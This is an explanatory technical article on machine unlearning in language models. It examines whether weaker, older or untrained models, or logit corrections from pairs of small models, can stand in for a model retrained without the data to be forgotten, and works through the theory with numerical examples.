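# Using weaker models to define what a stronger model would say if it had never learned something

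## What it means to behave as if something had never been learned

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Much of the early interest came from European privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked whether that right extends to models already trained on it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this is still debated. Developers have since turned to unlearning to try to remove copyrighted books, poisoned data and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

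A language model stores what it learned from one sentence across billions of weights, tangled up with everything else, as Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues put it in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026). That information can't be deleted like a row in a database, so researchers define unlearning by its result. They split the training data into a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The goal is counterfactual ignorance, which means behaving as the model would have if it had been trained on the retain set alone.

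A model that had never learned about something may still answer a question about it. In the test data of *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), if a model's knowledge should end in 2016, the right answer to what "TikTok" means is an imitation of the sound of a clock. A refusal or gibberish would be wrong. A model that lacks the knowledge can also be confidently wrong. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on web data up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. When asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer.

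### The retrained reference

The standard reference for counterfactual ignorance is a model of the same size and recipe, trained again from scratch without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the goal as a minimisation. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of this retrained reference. Unlearning should then find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*),$$

where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions and $p$ ranges over whatever the method can produce.

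Two technical terms make this concrete. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, its logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities: if "Paris" has a logit of 5, "Lyon" has 3 and there are no other candidates, "Paris" gets about 88%. The usual choice for $D$ is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

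which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as $q$ gives less probability to answers that $p$ favours. If the retrained reference splits evenly between two answers and the unlearned model puts 90% on one of them, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.51 nats. (The nat is the unit that natural logarithms give; a difference of one nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.)

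The definition does not require the reference model to fail on the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that a retrained model may still get forgotten items right, because it generalises from similar items that stayed in the training data. Unlearning in this sense removes only the knowledge that training on the forget set added. Common shortcuts are therefore unreliable. Many methods pick a substitute target, such as a refusal, a uniform guess over the possible answers, or a very low probability for the old answer. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, point out that each target is exact only in the special case where the retrained model would respond the same way.

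The retrained reference itself varies, because training involves chance even when the data is identical. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this variation by teaching invented facts to small open models and retraining the reference several times. For nine facts in ten, the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) differed by no more than 0.93 nats between retraining runs. Differences smaller than that mean little in their set-up.

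*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of a "safe" comparison model somewhat arbitrary, because any distribution of models would do if it does not depend on the forget set and yields a useful model. On a generous reading, this would allow a weaker model trained without the forget set. But "safe" here is meant in the privacy sense, which requires only that the forget set left no trace. A weaker model could meet that requirement without giving the answers the strong model would have given. The paper's own experiments use the ordinary retrained model as the reference.

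### Why the reference is usually missing

Retraining a frontier model is too expensive. It takes millions of GPU hours, as Merchant and Levy note in *Divergence Decoding* (2026), and requests to remove material keep arriving after the model is in use. A university can afford to train smaller models, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter ones in *DatedGPT*, which took roughly 2,000 GPU hours each.

The traditional alternative to retraining, which takes less compute, is gradient ascent. It runs training backwards, adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable, while further training on the retain set is meant to preserve everything else. This procedure has no natural stopping point. The loss on a forgotten item should rise to the value it would have in the retrained reference and then stay there, but that value is unknown and differs from item to item. Georgiev and colleagues call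 this the missing targets problem. When they ran SCRUB, an unlearning method from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, on a standard set of small images, different images reached the right level at different times and then went past it, so no single stopping time suited them all. Raising the loss can also be wrong from the start, because an item in the forget set may have a duplicate in the retain set, in which case its loss may not need to rise.

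Yang and Yeung saw the same overshoot in language models. At matched levels of forgetting, methods that push probabilities down ended about 5 to 7 nats of KL divergence from the retrained reference, compared with about 2 to 4 nats for methods that steer the model back towards its state before it learned the facts.

Overshooting can matter in practice. Merchant and Levy give the example of a bank that wants to know how a model would have made decisions before the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose an informed observer at the time would have put the chance of a recession at 20%. A model that has over-forgotten the crisis would put it lower, so the bank would test its strategy against a more optimistic forecast than anyone it wanted to simulate would have made.

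### Removing records and removing capabilities

"Unlearning" covers two aims that need different references, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose a separate name for each. Untraining removes the influence of particular records, such as one person's emails or one publisher's articles. Its reference is a model retrained on all the data except those records. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or capability, of which the forget set is only a sample. Its reference is a model retrained without any example of that concept or capability, including examples missing from the forget set.

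Untraining a set of records can require the opposite of removing the capability they illustrate. If a model never memorised the records and would answer the same way without them, untraining should leave it unchanged, whereas removing the capability would take a large change.

This distinction matters a lot for a developer considering a weaker model as the target. Deleting one patient's file should leave the strong model's knowledge of medicine intact. A model retrained without the file would therefore be almost the same as the strong model, and a model that is worse at medicine is a poor guide to the retrained one. When removing dangerous knowledge, the developer wants a large drop in ability and may not mind if the model ends up less able than one that had never learned it. Merchant and Levy, for instance, allow that aggressive suppression is reasonable for toxic content.

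For capability removal, though, the retrained reference may not be safe. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman could still produce something resembling him, because generative models combine what they have learned. Likewise, a model retrained without a paper on designing viruses could still produce something resembling its contents. A developer might therefore match the counterfactual exactly and still be unhappy with the result, in which case the developer wants to suppress certain outputs, which is not quite the same goal as counterfactual ignorance. For very general abilities, the counterfactual may not even be well defined. Triantafillou and colleagues cite edge detection in images, which arises from so many examples that there is no natural set to leave out.

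### Weaker models as substitute targets

To imitate the retrained reference, a developer needs its answers but not its weights. With those answers, the developer could use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output distribution of another model, the teacher. If the teacher assigns "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, the student learns the same split instead of learning only that "Paris" is correct. Georgiev and colleagues show that fine-tuning on a retrained model's outputs works as an unlearning method for image classifiers, so the remaining problem is to find a source of similar outputs that takes less compute than retraining.

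Some methods get the target answers from the strong model itself. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the model's answers on data it has never seen, on the assumption that it should treat a forgotten item like an unseen one. *CiPO* (2026) prompts the model to invent an alternative answer and reasoning that leads to it, partly to avoid the mismatch that a separate teacher could introduce.

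A weaker model is another source, and it is appealing because it already exists or costs little to train. But it also differs from the strong model in many ways unrelated to the forget set. These differences make up the capability gap, and a student that copies the weaker model may acquire them along with its ignorance of the forget set. How serious this is depends on which weaker model the developer uses, and the literature describes four quite different kinds.

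The easiest weak model to obtain is a small one trained on everything, such as the smallest member of a commercial model family. It may still contain the unwanted knowledge, because it was trained on the forget set too, and a fact that appears thousands of times on the web may well be stored as firmly in a small model as in a large one. It may also fail at long arithmetic, a skill that unlearning was not meant to remove. This choice is odd given Merchant and Levy's own design. In their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, they use a small model trained on both the forget and retain sets to represent a model that *has* the unwanted knowledge.

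The other small model in that design is trained without the forget set, which takes a fraction of the compute needed to retrain the large model. It knows nothing of the excluded material beyond what it can infer from the remaining data. But it is still less capable than the large model, so Merchant and Levy don't use its answers directly. They add the logit difference between the two small models to the large model's logits, so that weaknesses the small models share should roughly cancel.

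An untrained model has random weights and has learned nothing. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat et al., 2022) introduced it as an "incompetent teacher" for the forget set. *RULER* (2026), which tried the idea on tabular data, describes the teacher as a randomly initialised network. Nearly all of the difference between this teacher and the stronger model is a capability gap, so the method depends on using the teacher only for the examples to be forgotten. Other teachers fall between this extreme and full retraining. The teacher in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains briefly on a small support set, and its accuracy on the forgotten items gets closer to the retrained model's as training continues.

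The last candidate is an older model, whose data ended before the unwanted material existed. It seems the most natural stand-in for a model that never learned about recent events, and whether it is weak in other ways depends on how its makers built it. The *DatedGPT* models share one recipe and roughly the same amount of text, and their average benchmark scores run only from 39.4 to 41.8, so an early cutoff did little harm to their general ability. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a larger loss with a much earlier cutoff. It compares a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 with a "modern twin" of the same architecture and training compute. The old model scored lower, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Its makers suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects contribute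 to the rest. The old model also learned some details of the Second World War despite its cutoff, because some documents were misdated or edited later.

An earlier checkpoint of the strong model can also serve as the weaker model. It has the same size and architecture, but it lacks everything the model learned afterwards, including what it should retain. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, rolling back to the checkpoint from before training on the forget set raised the loss on retained facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retrained reference.

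### Three tests for a substitute

Whichever model supplies the answers, the evidence on it bears on three tests:

1. Does the target match the retrained reference on forgotten questions?
2. Does it leave other abilities alone?
3. Can an outsider tell that somebody used it?

Passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass the others. A model that guesses at random is useless, but as Georgiev and colleagues point out, it would pass a popular detection test that compares forgotten items with fresh ones, because it treats both alike.

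It is hard to measure whether an unlearned model matches the retrained reference on forgotten questions. Yang and Yeung found that unlearned models could match the reference on the exact phrasings used in training and still hold the facts. On new paraphrases, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts the models had never learned. Some scores also rely on an untested assumption about how the reference would answer. The zero retrain forgetting score of Chundawat et al. is attractive because it needs no retrained model, but it measures how closely the unlearned model's answers on the forget set resemble those of an untrained model, the "incompetent teacher". A high score shows that the unlearned model copied this teacher, but not that the retrained reference would have answered the same way.

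*A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) discusses membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. It repeats an argument from Chundawat et al. that an attacker can learn as much from an abnormally low probability as from a very high one. The best value is therefore the one the retrained reference would give.

An outsider who can train the model can use a stronger test, called relearning, which trains the model briefly on the forget set and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If the model recovers a deleted biography in ten steps and the retrained reference needs a thousand, the biography was probably hidden rather than removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that copying an ignorant model's outputs holds up under this test when the student starts from random weights, but the strong model does not start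 from random weights. The comparison with the reference matters here too. Yang and Yeung retaught the forget set and checked whether the model's behaviour on other text returned to the original's, within a fixed limit. Their own retrained references met that limit in only 7 of 45 cases.

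## Theory: how a weaker model's answers differ from an ignorant strong model's

A weaker model that never saw the forget set and a strong model retrained without it lack the same material, but they can still answer the same question differently. Take one question and write $p_D$ for the deployed strong model's distribution over the possible answers, $p_R$ for the retrained reference's and $p_W$ for the weaker model's. For any answer $y$,

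$$\log p_D(y) - \log p_W(y) = [\log p_D(y) - \log p_R(y)] + [\log p_R(y) - \log p_W(y)].$$

The right-hand side only subtracts $\log p_R$ and adds it back, but this separates two effects. The difference $\log p_D - \log p_R$ is the forget set's contribution, which unlearning should remove, because the two models share a size and a recipe and differ only in whether they trained on the forget set. The difference $\log p_R - \log p_W$ is the capability gap, which unlearning should leave alone, because neither model has seen the forget set and they differ in general ability. A strong model that copies $p_W$ exactly loses the capability gap along with the forget set's contribution.

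Cong and colleagues define the forget set's contribution in the same way and note that subtracting it from the strong model's log-probabilities would give the retrained reference exactly. However, computing that contribution requires $p_R$. A developer who has a weaker model can compute the left-hand side of the equation, but that is the sum of two unknowns.

On a question unrelated to the forget set, $p_D$ and $p_R$ are nearly the same, so almost all of the weaker model's difference from them is capability gap. Suppose both strong models put 97% on the right answer to a sum and 1% on each of three wrong ones, while the weaker model gives each answer 25%. Copying the weaker model would then change the strong model's answer distribution by 1.22 nats of KL divergence without removing anything it was meant to forget. Developers can avoid most of this by using the weaker model only on prompts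 about the forgotten material, but some of those prompts also require general ability. For example, if a user supplies two years of revenue for a forgotten company and asks for its growth rate, the answer depends on arithmetic that the model should have kept.

All this assumes that the weaker model, unlike the smallest member of a commercial family, trained without the forget set.

### An example with four answers

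Suppose the forget set consists of news reports about which of four companies bought a robotics start-up. The deployed model was trained on these reports and gives the four companies probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The retrained reference was trained only on the remaining data, which mention that the first company was the start-up's largest customer and that the fourth was short of cash. It uses these facts to make an informed guess of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The weaker model was trained on the same remaining data but does not make this inference, so it gives each company 0.25.

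| Company | $p_D$ | $p_R$ | $p_W$ | Forget set's contribution (nats) | Capability gap (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.81 | +0.47 | +1.28 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1.79 | +0.18 | −1.61 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.90 | −0.22 | −2.12 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −2.53 |

Total variation distance can measure how far $p_W$ is from $p_R$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each answer, which here is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.20.

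The other measure is $\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, p_W)$, in the direction that *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses to state its ideal target. By definition, this is the average of the capability-gap column, weighted by the reference's probabilities: 0.40 × 0.47 + 0.30 × 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.22 − 0.10 × 0.92, or about 0.106 nats. So when the weaker model is clean, the divergence remaining after copying it is the average capability gap.

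Copying the weaker model reduces the deployed model's divergence from the reference from 0.754 nats to 0.106, or by about 86%. On a single question the remainder would be hard to notice. The weaker model's log-probability for the first company is 0.47 nats below the reference's, well within the 0.93 nats by which Yang and Yeung's retraining runs could differ on one fact. But retraining noise can shift answers in either direction, while a capability gap tends to shift them in the same direction across questions. Over a hundred independent questions like this one, the divergence adds up to 10.6 nats. Someone who knew both distributions and saw one answer to each question could typically tell them apart at odds of about 40,000 to 1.

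### Forgotten answers that the retained data still support

Cong and colleagues call a case like the first company's 40% "mixed evidence", because the answer is tied to the forget set but partly supported by the retained data. Their objection to hand-picked targets applies most strongly here. A method that makes only the exact forgotten sentence less likely may leave its paraphrases intact, while one that makes everything similar less likely also removes what the retained data would have supported. They also object to the targets used for retained questions, where methods typically train the model to keep its old answers. Those answers can be wrong targets too, because the forget set may have contributed to some of them.

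They also prove a lower bound on the damage. Let $A$ be the set of answers that a method suppresses, let $\rho = p_R(A)$ be the probability that the reference gives to that set, and let $\alpha$ be the most that the method leaves on it. If $\alpha < \rho$, any resulting distribution $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha.$$

The proof is short. Total variation is the largest disagreement over all sets of answers, so it is at least the disagreement over $A$, which is at least $\rho - \alpha$. If one lumps the answers into "in $A$" and "not in $A$", the same reasoning gives a bound on the KL divergence:

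$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \pi) \ge \rho \log\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the example, a method that pushes the first company down to 1% ends at least 0.39 from the reference in total variation and at least 1.18 nats from it in KL divergence. The untouched model is only 0.754 nats from the reference, so by that measure the developer would have done better to leave the model alone. Refusal is more extreme because it suppresses all four companies. If the reference always names one of them, $\rho$ is 1 and a near-certain refusal is almost as far from the reference as a distribution can be.

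Cong and colleagues state this bound for suppression and refusal. Their proposition does not cover weaker models, but its proof does not depend on where $\pi$ came from, so the same argument applies to $p_W$. With $p_W$ as the target, the target misses the reference by at least $p_R(A) - p_W(A)$ for every set $A$. This lower bound is 0.15 when $A$ contains only the first company, and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, the full distance, when it contains the first two. A weaker model therefore fails on answers that the reference can partly work out and the weaker model can't. It fails less badly than a refusal because it still gives those answers some probability.

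A reference model retrained without some data can still predict that data surprisingly well. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to rank large American stocks by how volatile they would be over the next five days, then retrained them with one year missing. A Transformer retrained without 2020, the year of the Covid crash, still ranked stocks during 2020 with a correlation of 0.51 to the true order, compared with 0.55 for the model that had trained on 2020. When Ye instead used an unlearning method that pushes predictions for the deleted year towards noise, the correlation on 2020 fell towards zero, and skill on a later test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Retraining without the deleted year had changed skill on that test year by no more than about 3%.

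For calmer years, leaving the year out barely changed the models' errors on it. The forget set's contribution was close to zero, so almost all a noise target could remove was ability. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, because they are very different from these forecasters and because noise is a cruder target than most weaker models would be.

Language models can sometimes reconstruct a missing fact from hints scattered through their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document identified the place. Afterwards, a model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared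 them, but performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar but less consistent difference. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always replies in German. They then showed each model a conversation in that style and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could infer that it was Pangolin and GPT-4o mini couldn't, but GPT-4o couldn't identify the other two chatbots.

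If this ability keeps growing with general capability, the gap between $p_R$ and $p_W$ will be widest for the strongest models, whose developers have the most reason to look for a substitute. The models in these two studies are all old now, and a current frontier model retrained without a topic would probably recover more of it than they did.

### Correcting the strong model with two small ones

Merchant and Levy's logit difference is one of several methods that correct the strong model's answers instead of replacing them. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) trained a small model to produce a correction to a larger model's logits, which works even if the developer has no access to the larger model's weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) instead trained an assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracted the assistant's logits from the larger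 model's.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, use a pair. They start from a small model that has seen neither set, fine-tune one copy on the forget set and another on the retain set, and compare the two at every token. Write $s_F$ for the copy that has seen the forget set and $s_R$ for the clean copy. The corrected distribution is

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y) = \log p_D(y) - \alpha\,[\log s_F(y) - \log s_R(y)],$$

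followed by rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in the bound above. If $s_F$ likes an answer much more than $s_R$ does, the correction lowers it, and in the opposite case the correction raises it. Where the two small models agree, even on a wrong answer, nothing changes.

When would this give the retrained reference? If the auxiliary models were as large as the strong one and had the same training, $s_F$ would be $p_D$, $s_R$ would be $p_R$, and $\alpha = 1$ would work perfectly. That is only a sanity check, since a developer who had $p_R$ would not need the method. Proposition 1 of Suriyakumar and colleagues covers smaller auxiliaries. Suppose the small models' difference is proportional to the large models' difference for every answer:

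$$\log s_F(y) - \log s_R(y) = m\,[\log p_D(y) - \log p_R(y)].$$

Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then cancels the forget set's contribution, leaving $\log p_R$.

Let $s_R$ be the weaker model from before, which gives each company 0.25. After training on the news reports, its twin $s_F$ gives roughly 0.547, 0.149, 0.141 and 0.163. It has learned the answer less firmly than the strong model did. With $\alpha = 2$, the correction divides each of the strong model's probabilities by the square of $s_F/s_R$. For the first company, that is 0.90/(0.547/0.25)², or 0.188. The other three come to 0.141, 0.094 and 0.047. Dividing all four by their sum gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same probabilities as the retrained reference.

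The corrected distribution contains the reference's informed guess about which company is the likelier buyer, even though the clean small model can't predict this. The guess comes from the strong model, whose 90% combined what it could infer with what it had read. The correction subtracts the small pair's estimate of the second part.

The result depends heavily on the strength:

| Target | Probabilities for the four companies | Total variation from $p_R$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \cdot)$ in nats |
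|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.900, 0.050, 0.030, 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.754 |
| Correction, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.710, 0.145, 0.092, 0.053 | 0.31 | 0.208 |
| Correction, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction, $\alpha = 3$ | 0.153, 0.422, 0.297, 0.128 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| Copying the clean small model | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.106 |

Measured by KL divergence, the correction does better than copying the clean small model only for strengths between about 1.3 and 2.75, so it does worse at $\alpha = 1$. A distance alone does not show whether a target forgets too much or too little. Copying $s_F$, the small model that did read the news, would also leave about 0.106 nats, but it would err in the other direction, giving the first company 55% instead of 40%.

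### What the proportionality assumption demands

A departure from exact proportionality is harmless if it is the same for every answer. In the example, the small models' difference is half the large models' difference plus 0.377 for every company, and the extra 0.377 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Cong and colleagues prove more generally that if an estimated correction is off by a shared amount plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on each answer, the result is within $2\varepsilon$ nats of the reference, however large the shared amount is.

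Those can be serious. Suppose the small model learned from the news reports only that one of the two largest companies had bought the start-up, and gives the four companies probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The correction then scales the first and second companies' probabilities by the same factor. The strong model's odds for the first over the second therefore stay at 18 to 1 at every value of $\alpha$, although the reference's odds are 4 to 3. With $\alpha = 2$, the corrected model gives the second company about 4%, while the reference gives it 30%.

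The proposition needs $m$ to be constant only among the answers to one question, but a developer who sets a single $\alpha$ for the whole model needs the same $m$ for every question, and there is little reason to expect that. Both models may memorise a fact that appears on thousands of pages, which would put $m$ near 1. If a fact appears only twice, the large model may learn it and the small one miss it, and then $m$ is zero and no strength of correction will help. The pair also has no difference to subtract when the strong model inferred something by combining the forget set with other data and the small model did not infer it.

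A fixed strength can also affect models unevenly because some are more confident than others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this when adding a stronger model's logits, as a hint, to those of several weaker models. The hint had more effect on models with small, flat logits than on models with sharply peaked ones. At intermediate hint levels, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones on competition mathematics problems. Rescaling the logits at each step is a simple fix once someone notices the problem.

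Work on other uses of logit differences suggests that the choice of small model matters too. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with the sign reversed to transfer the effect of reasoning training from small models to large ones. They suspected that too large a capability gap hinders the transfer. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) studied how changes in training data affect models of different sizes, and found that it was mainly very small models, about 370 times smaller than the large one, that predicted these effects poorly.

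Removing the same data can have opposite effects on weak and strong models. When Ye deleted the 2020 data, the three best architectures forecast later years better, while a four-parameter regression did slightly worse. A correction derived from the regression would have had the wrong sign for the strong models, although this result concerns forecasts of later years, not of 2020 itself.

*UCD* trains one copy of the small model on the forget set alone and the other on the retain set alone, so the two copies differ in both sets. The large models differ only in the forget set, since both trained on the retain set. On a retained question, $s_R$ will tend to prefer the right answer more than $s_F$ does, so the correction will push the strong model further towards that answer than retraining would have. A developer may welcome this, but it departs from counterfactual ignorance. Merchant and Levy's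 design, which trains one small model on both sets and the other on the retain set alone, is closer to what the proposition describes.

Suriyakumar and colleagues present their argument as an intuition rather than a full explanation, and accept that strict proportionality may be too strong an assumption. Their looser condition applies only to answers that the forget set made more likely. For these answers, the ratio of the small models' difference to the large models' difference must lie between two constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Any $\alpha$ between $1/c_2$ and $1/c_1$ should then give a result close to the reference.

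The four-company example is a counterexample to this looser condition. Only the first company became more likely, and its ratio is 0.783/0.811, or 0.97, which points to an $\alpha$ of about 1.04. Using that $\alpha$ leaves the first company at 70% instead of 40%. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the first company's share depends on how far the other three rise, which the condition does not constrain.

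It is also unclear how a developer would find the right $\alpha$. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and reported the best, judging partly by how closely the result matched a retrained model. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a developer who needs the method has no retrained model to compare against. They also did not try 2, the value the example requires. A developer could retrain a mid-sized model, find the $\alpha$ that works for it and use that value for the large model, but this further assumes that $m$ changes predictably with size.

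Cong and colleagues' own method, EASE, tries to estimate the forget set's contribution more directly. It builds two assistants from shortened copies of the deployed model. EASE subtracts the logits of the first, which learns the forget set and retained examples on similar subjects, and adds back the logits of the second, which learns only those retained examples. The correction is exact if the second assistant captures exactly the retained knowledge that the subtraction removed by mistake. Instead of assuming that small models change in proportion to large ones, EASE assumes that the developer can identify the retained examples most at risk.

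### When copying the weaker model is right

Copying the weaker model gives the right answer when the capability gap is zero, meaning that the retrained reference would have done no better. The clearest case is a fact that reasoning cannot recover. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such "arbitrary facts" as ones where the correct answer to each question is picked at random from a list, with every item equally likely and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays nearly fit this definition. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only spread its guesses over 365 dates, however capable it is. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

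For a question like this, $p_R$ and $p_W$ should be almost identical, and a developer could skip the logit difference, but only if the retained data contain no other copy of the fact. Einstein's birthday appears in so many places that deleting one biography would not lower the probability the retrained reference assigns to it.

It also requires that the fact be arbitrary given the retained data. If a retained interview mentions that someone turned forty during a festival in June, a strong model might narrow that person's birthday to a week while a weaker one still guesses. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as the results of calculations. If we deleted a page of worked sums and retrained the strong model, it would still get the sums right, so a weaker model would be the wrong guide to its answers.

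Even for a truly arbitrary fact, the two models may differ in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues' definition allows "I don't know" as a valid response, with a probability that varies by question. Suppose the retrained reference says "I don't know" 80% of the time and the weaker model only 10%, and both spread the remaining probability evenly over the days of the year. Their relative probabilities for the dates are identical, yet the total variation distance is 0.70, much more than in the example of the four companies. A developer could reduce this problem by copying only the relative probabilities of the dates and leaving how often the strong model hedges unchanged.

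The two models can also give the same answer when the retained data contain hints, because both will use obvious hints and neither will use hints that are faint enough. A plain weaker target is wrong when the strong model would make the inference from the hints and the weaker one would not. This approach therefore suits phone numbers, passwords and account numbers far better than chemistry or corporate history, where the remaining facts constrain the missing ones.

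A model can infer little about the birthplaces or book titles of TOFU's invented authors from anything else it has read, so a strong model retrained without the data has almost no advantage over a weaker one on these questions. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that a weaker model could stand in for the retrained one on a subject with more internal structure.

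## Comparisons across models: do small or older ones show what a large one would not know?

Researchers have compared many models of different sizes and ages without unlearning anything from them, and these comparisons test the theory's assumptions. Correcting a strong model with two small ones works only if missing data changes the small models in proportion to how it changes the large one. Copying a weaker model's answers requires a stronger assumption, that where the weaker model doesn't know something, it is wrong or unsure in the same way the strong model would be if it had never learned it.

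### How a change of training data affects small and large models

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six of the sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods picked the other four. The researchers measured each model's loss on six test sets, then checked whether the smaller models' losses rose and fell with the largest model's as the training data changed.

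The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute than the large one, generally correlated highly with the large model's losses. The correlation could be high even on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, where the small models did no better than guessing. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, while the loss changes whenever the probability of the right answer changes, even slightly.

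The smallest model, which had 19 times fewer parameters than the large one and used 370 times less compute, tracked it less well on two tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Both ask for a specific short answer, which is also how someone would normally check whether a model has forgotten a fact. SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, so a poor match there probably reflects differences in reading ability. TriviaQA bears more directly on stored facts, because a model with no document to consult has to recall the answer.

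Models can give different answers even when their losses are highly correlated. Suppose three training sets give a large model losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 nats on some question, and a small model losses of 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2. The correlation is perfect, but the large model gives the right answer a probability of 13.5%, 10.0% and 7.4%, and the small model gives it 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.6%. If the third training set is the one without the forget set, retraining would take the large model from 13.5% to 7.4%, while copying the small model would take it to 0.6%. A logit difference would do much better here. The small model's loss always changes by twice as much as the large model's, so a correction at half strength would take the large model to the correct 7.4%.

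The study is therefore encouraging for logit differences but offers almost no support for copying. It is limited as evidence about unlearning because its largest model is tiny by current standards and most of its experiments swapped whole training sets instead of removing one topic.

An experiment with image classifiers in the same paper comes closer. The researchers removed up to 10% of the training images, sometimes choosing those with the most influence on a particular test image, and in other runs removed up to three quarters of a class. They then measured the correct class's lead over the others on that test image. The lead in a narrow network changed roughly linearly with the lead in a network eight times wider. This is evidence about single items, but it covers only four test images. Each point also averages eight training runs, so a developer who trains one pair of small models would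 see much more noise.

### Which passages a model memorises

The best-known result for single items in language models is more discouraging. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could use a small model to predict what a large one would memorise. They used Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same data in the same order, and compared each smaller model with the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

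| Smaller model | Share of its memorised passages that the 12B model also memorised (precision) | Share of the 12B model's memorised passages that it also memorised (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If the 70M model can recite a passage, the 12B model almost certainly can too. But the 12B model recites about five times as many passages, so the 70M model's failure to recite one is weak evidence that the 12B model would also fail. A partly trained version of the 12B model is not a much better predictor. After about a sixth of its training, the 12B model could recite only half of the passages it had seen so far that it could recite by the end of training.

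The smallest model in a commercial family may already lack most of what the largest one can reproduce. But nobody chose what it lacks, so it lacks material from the retain set as well as the forget set.

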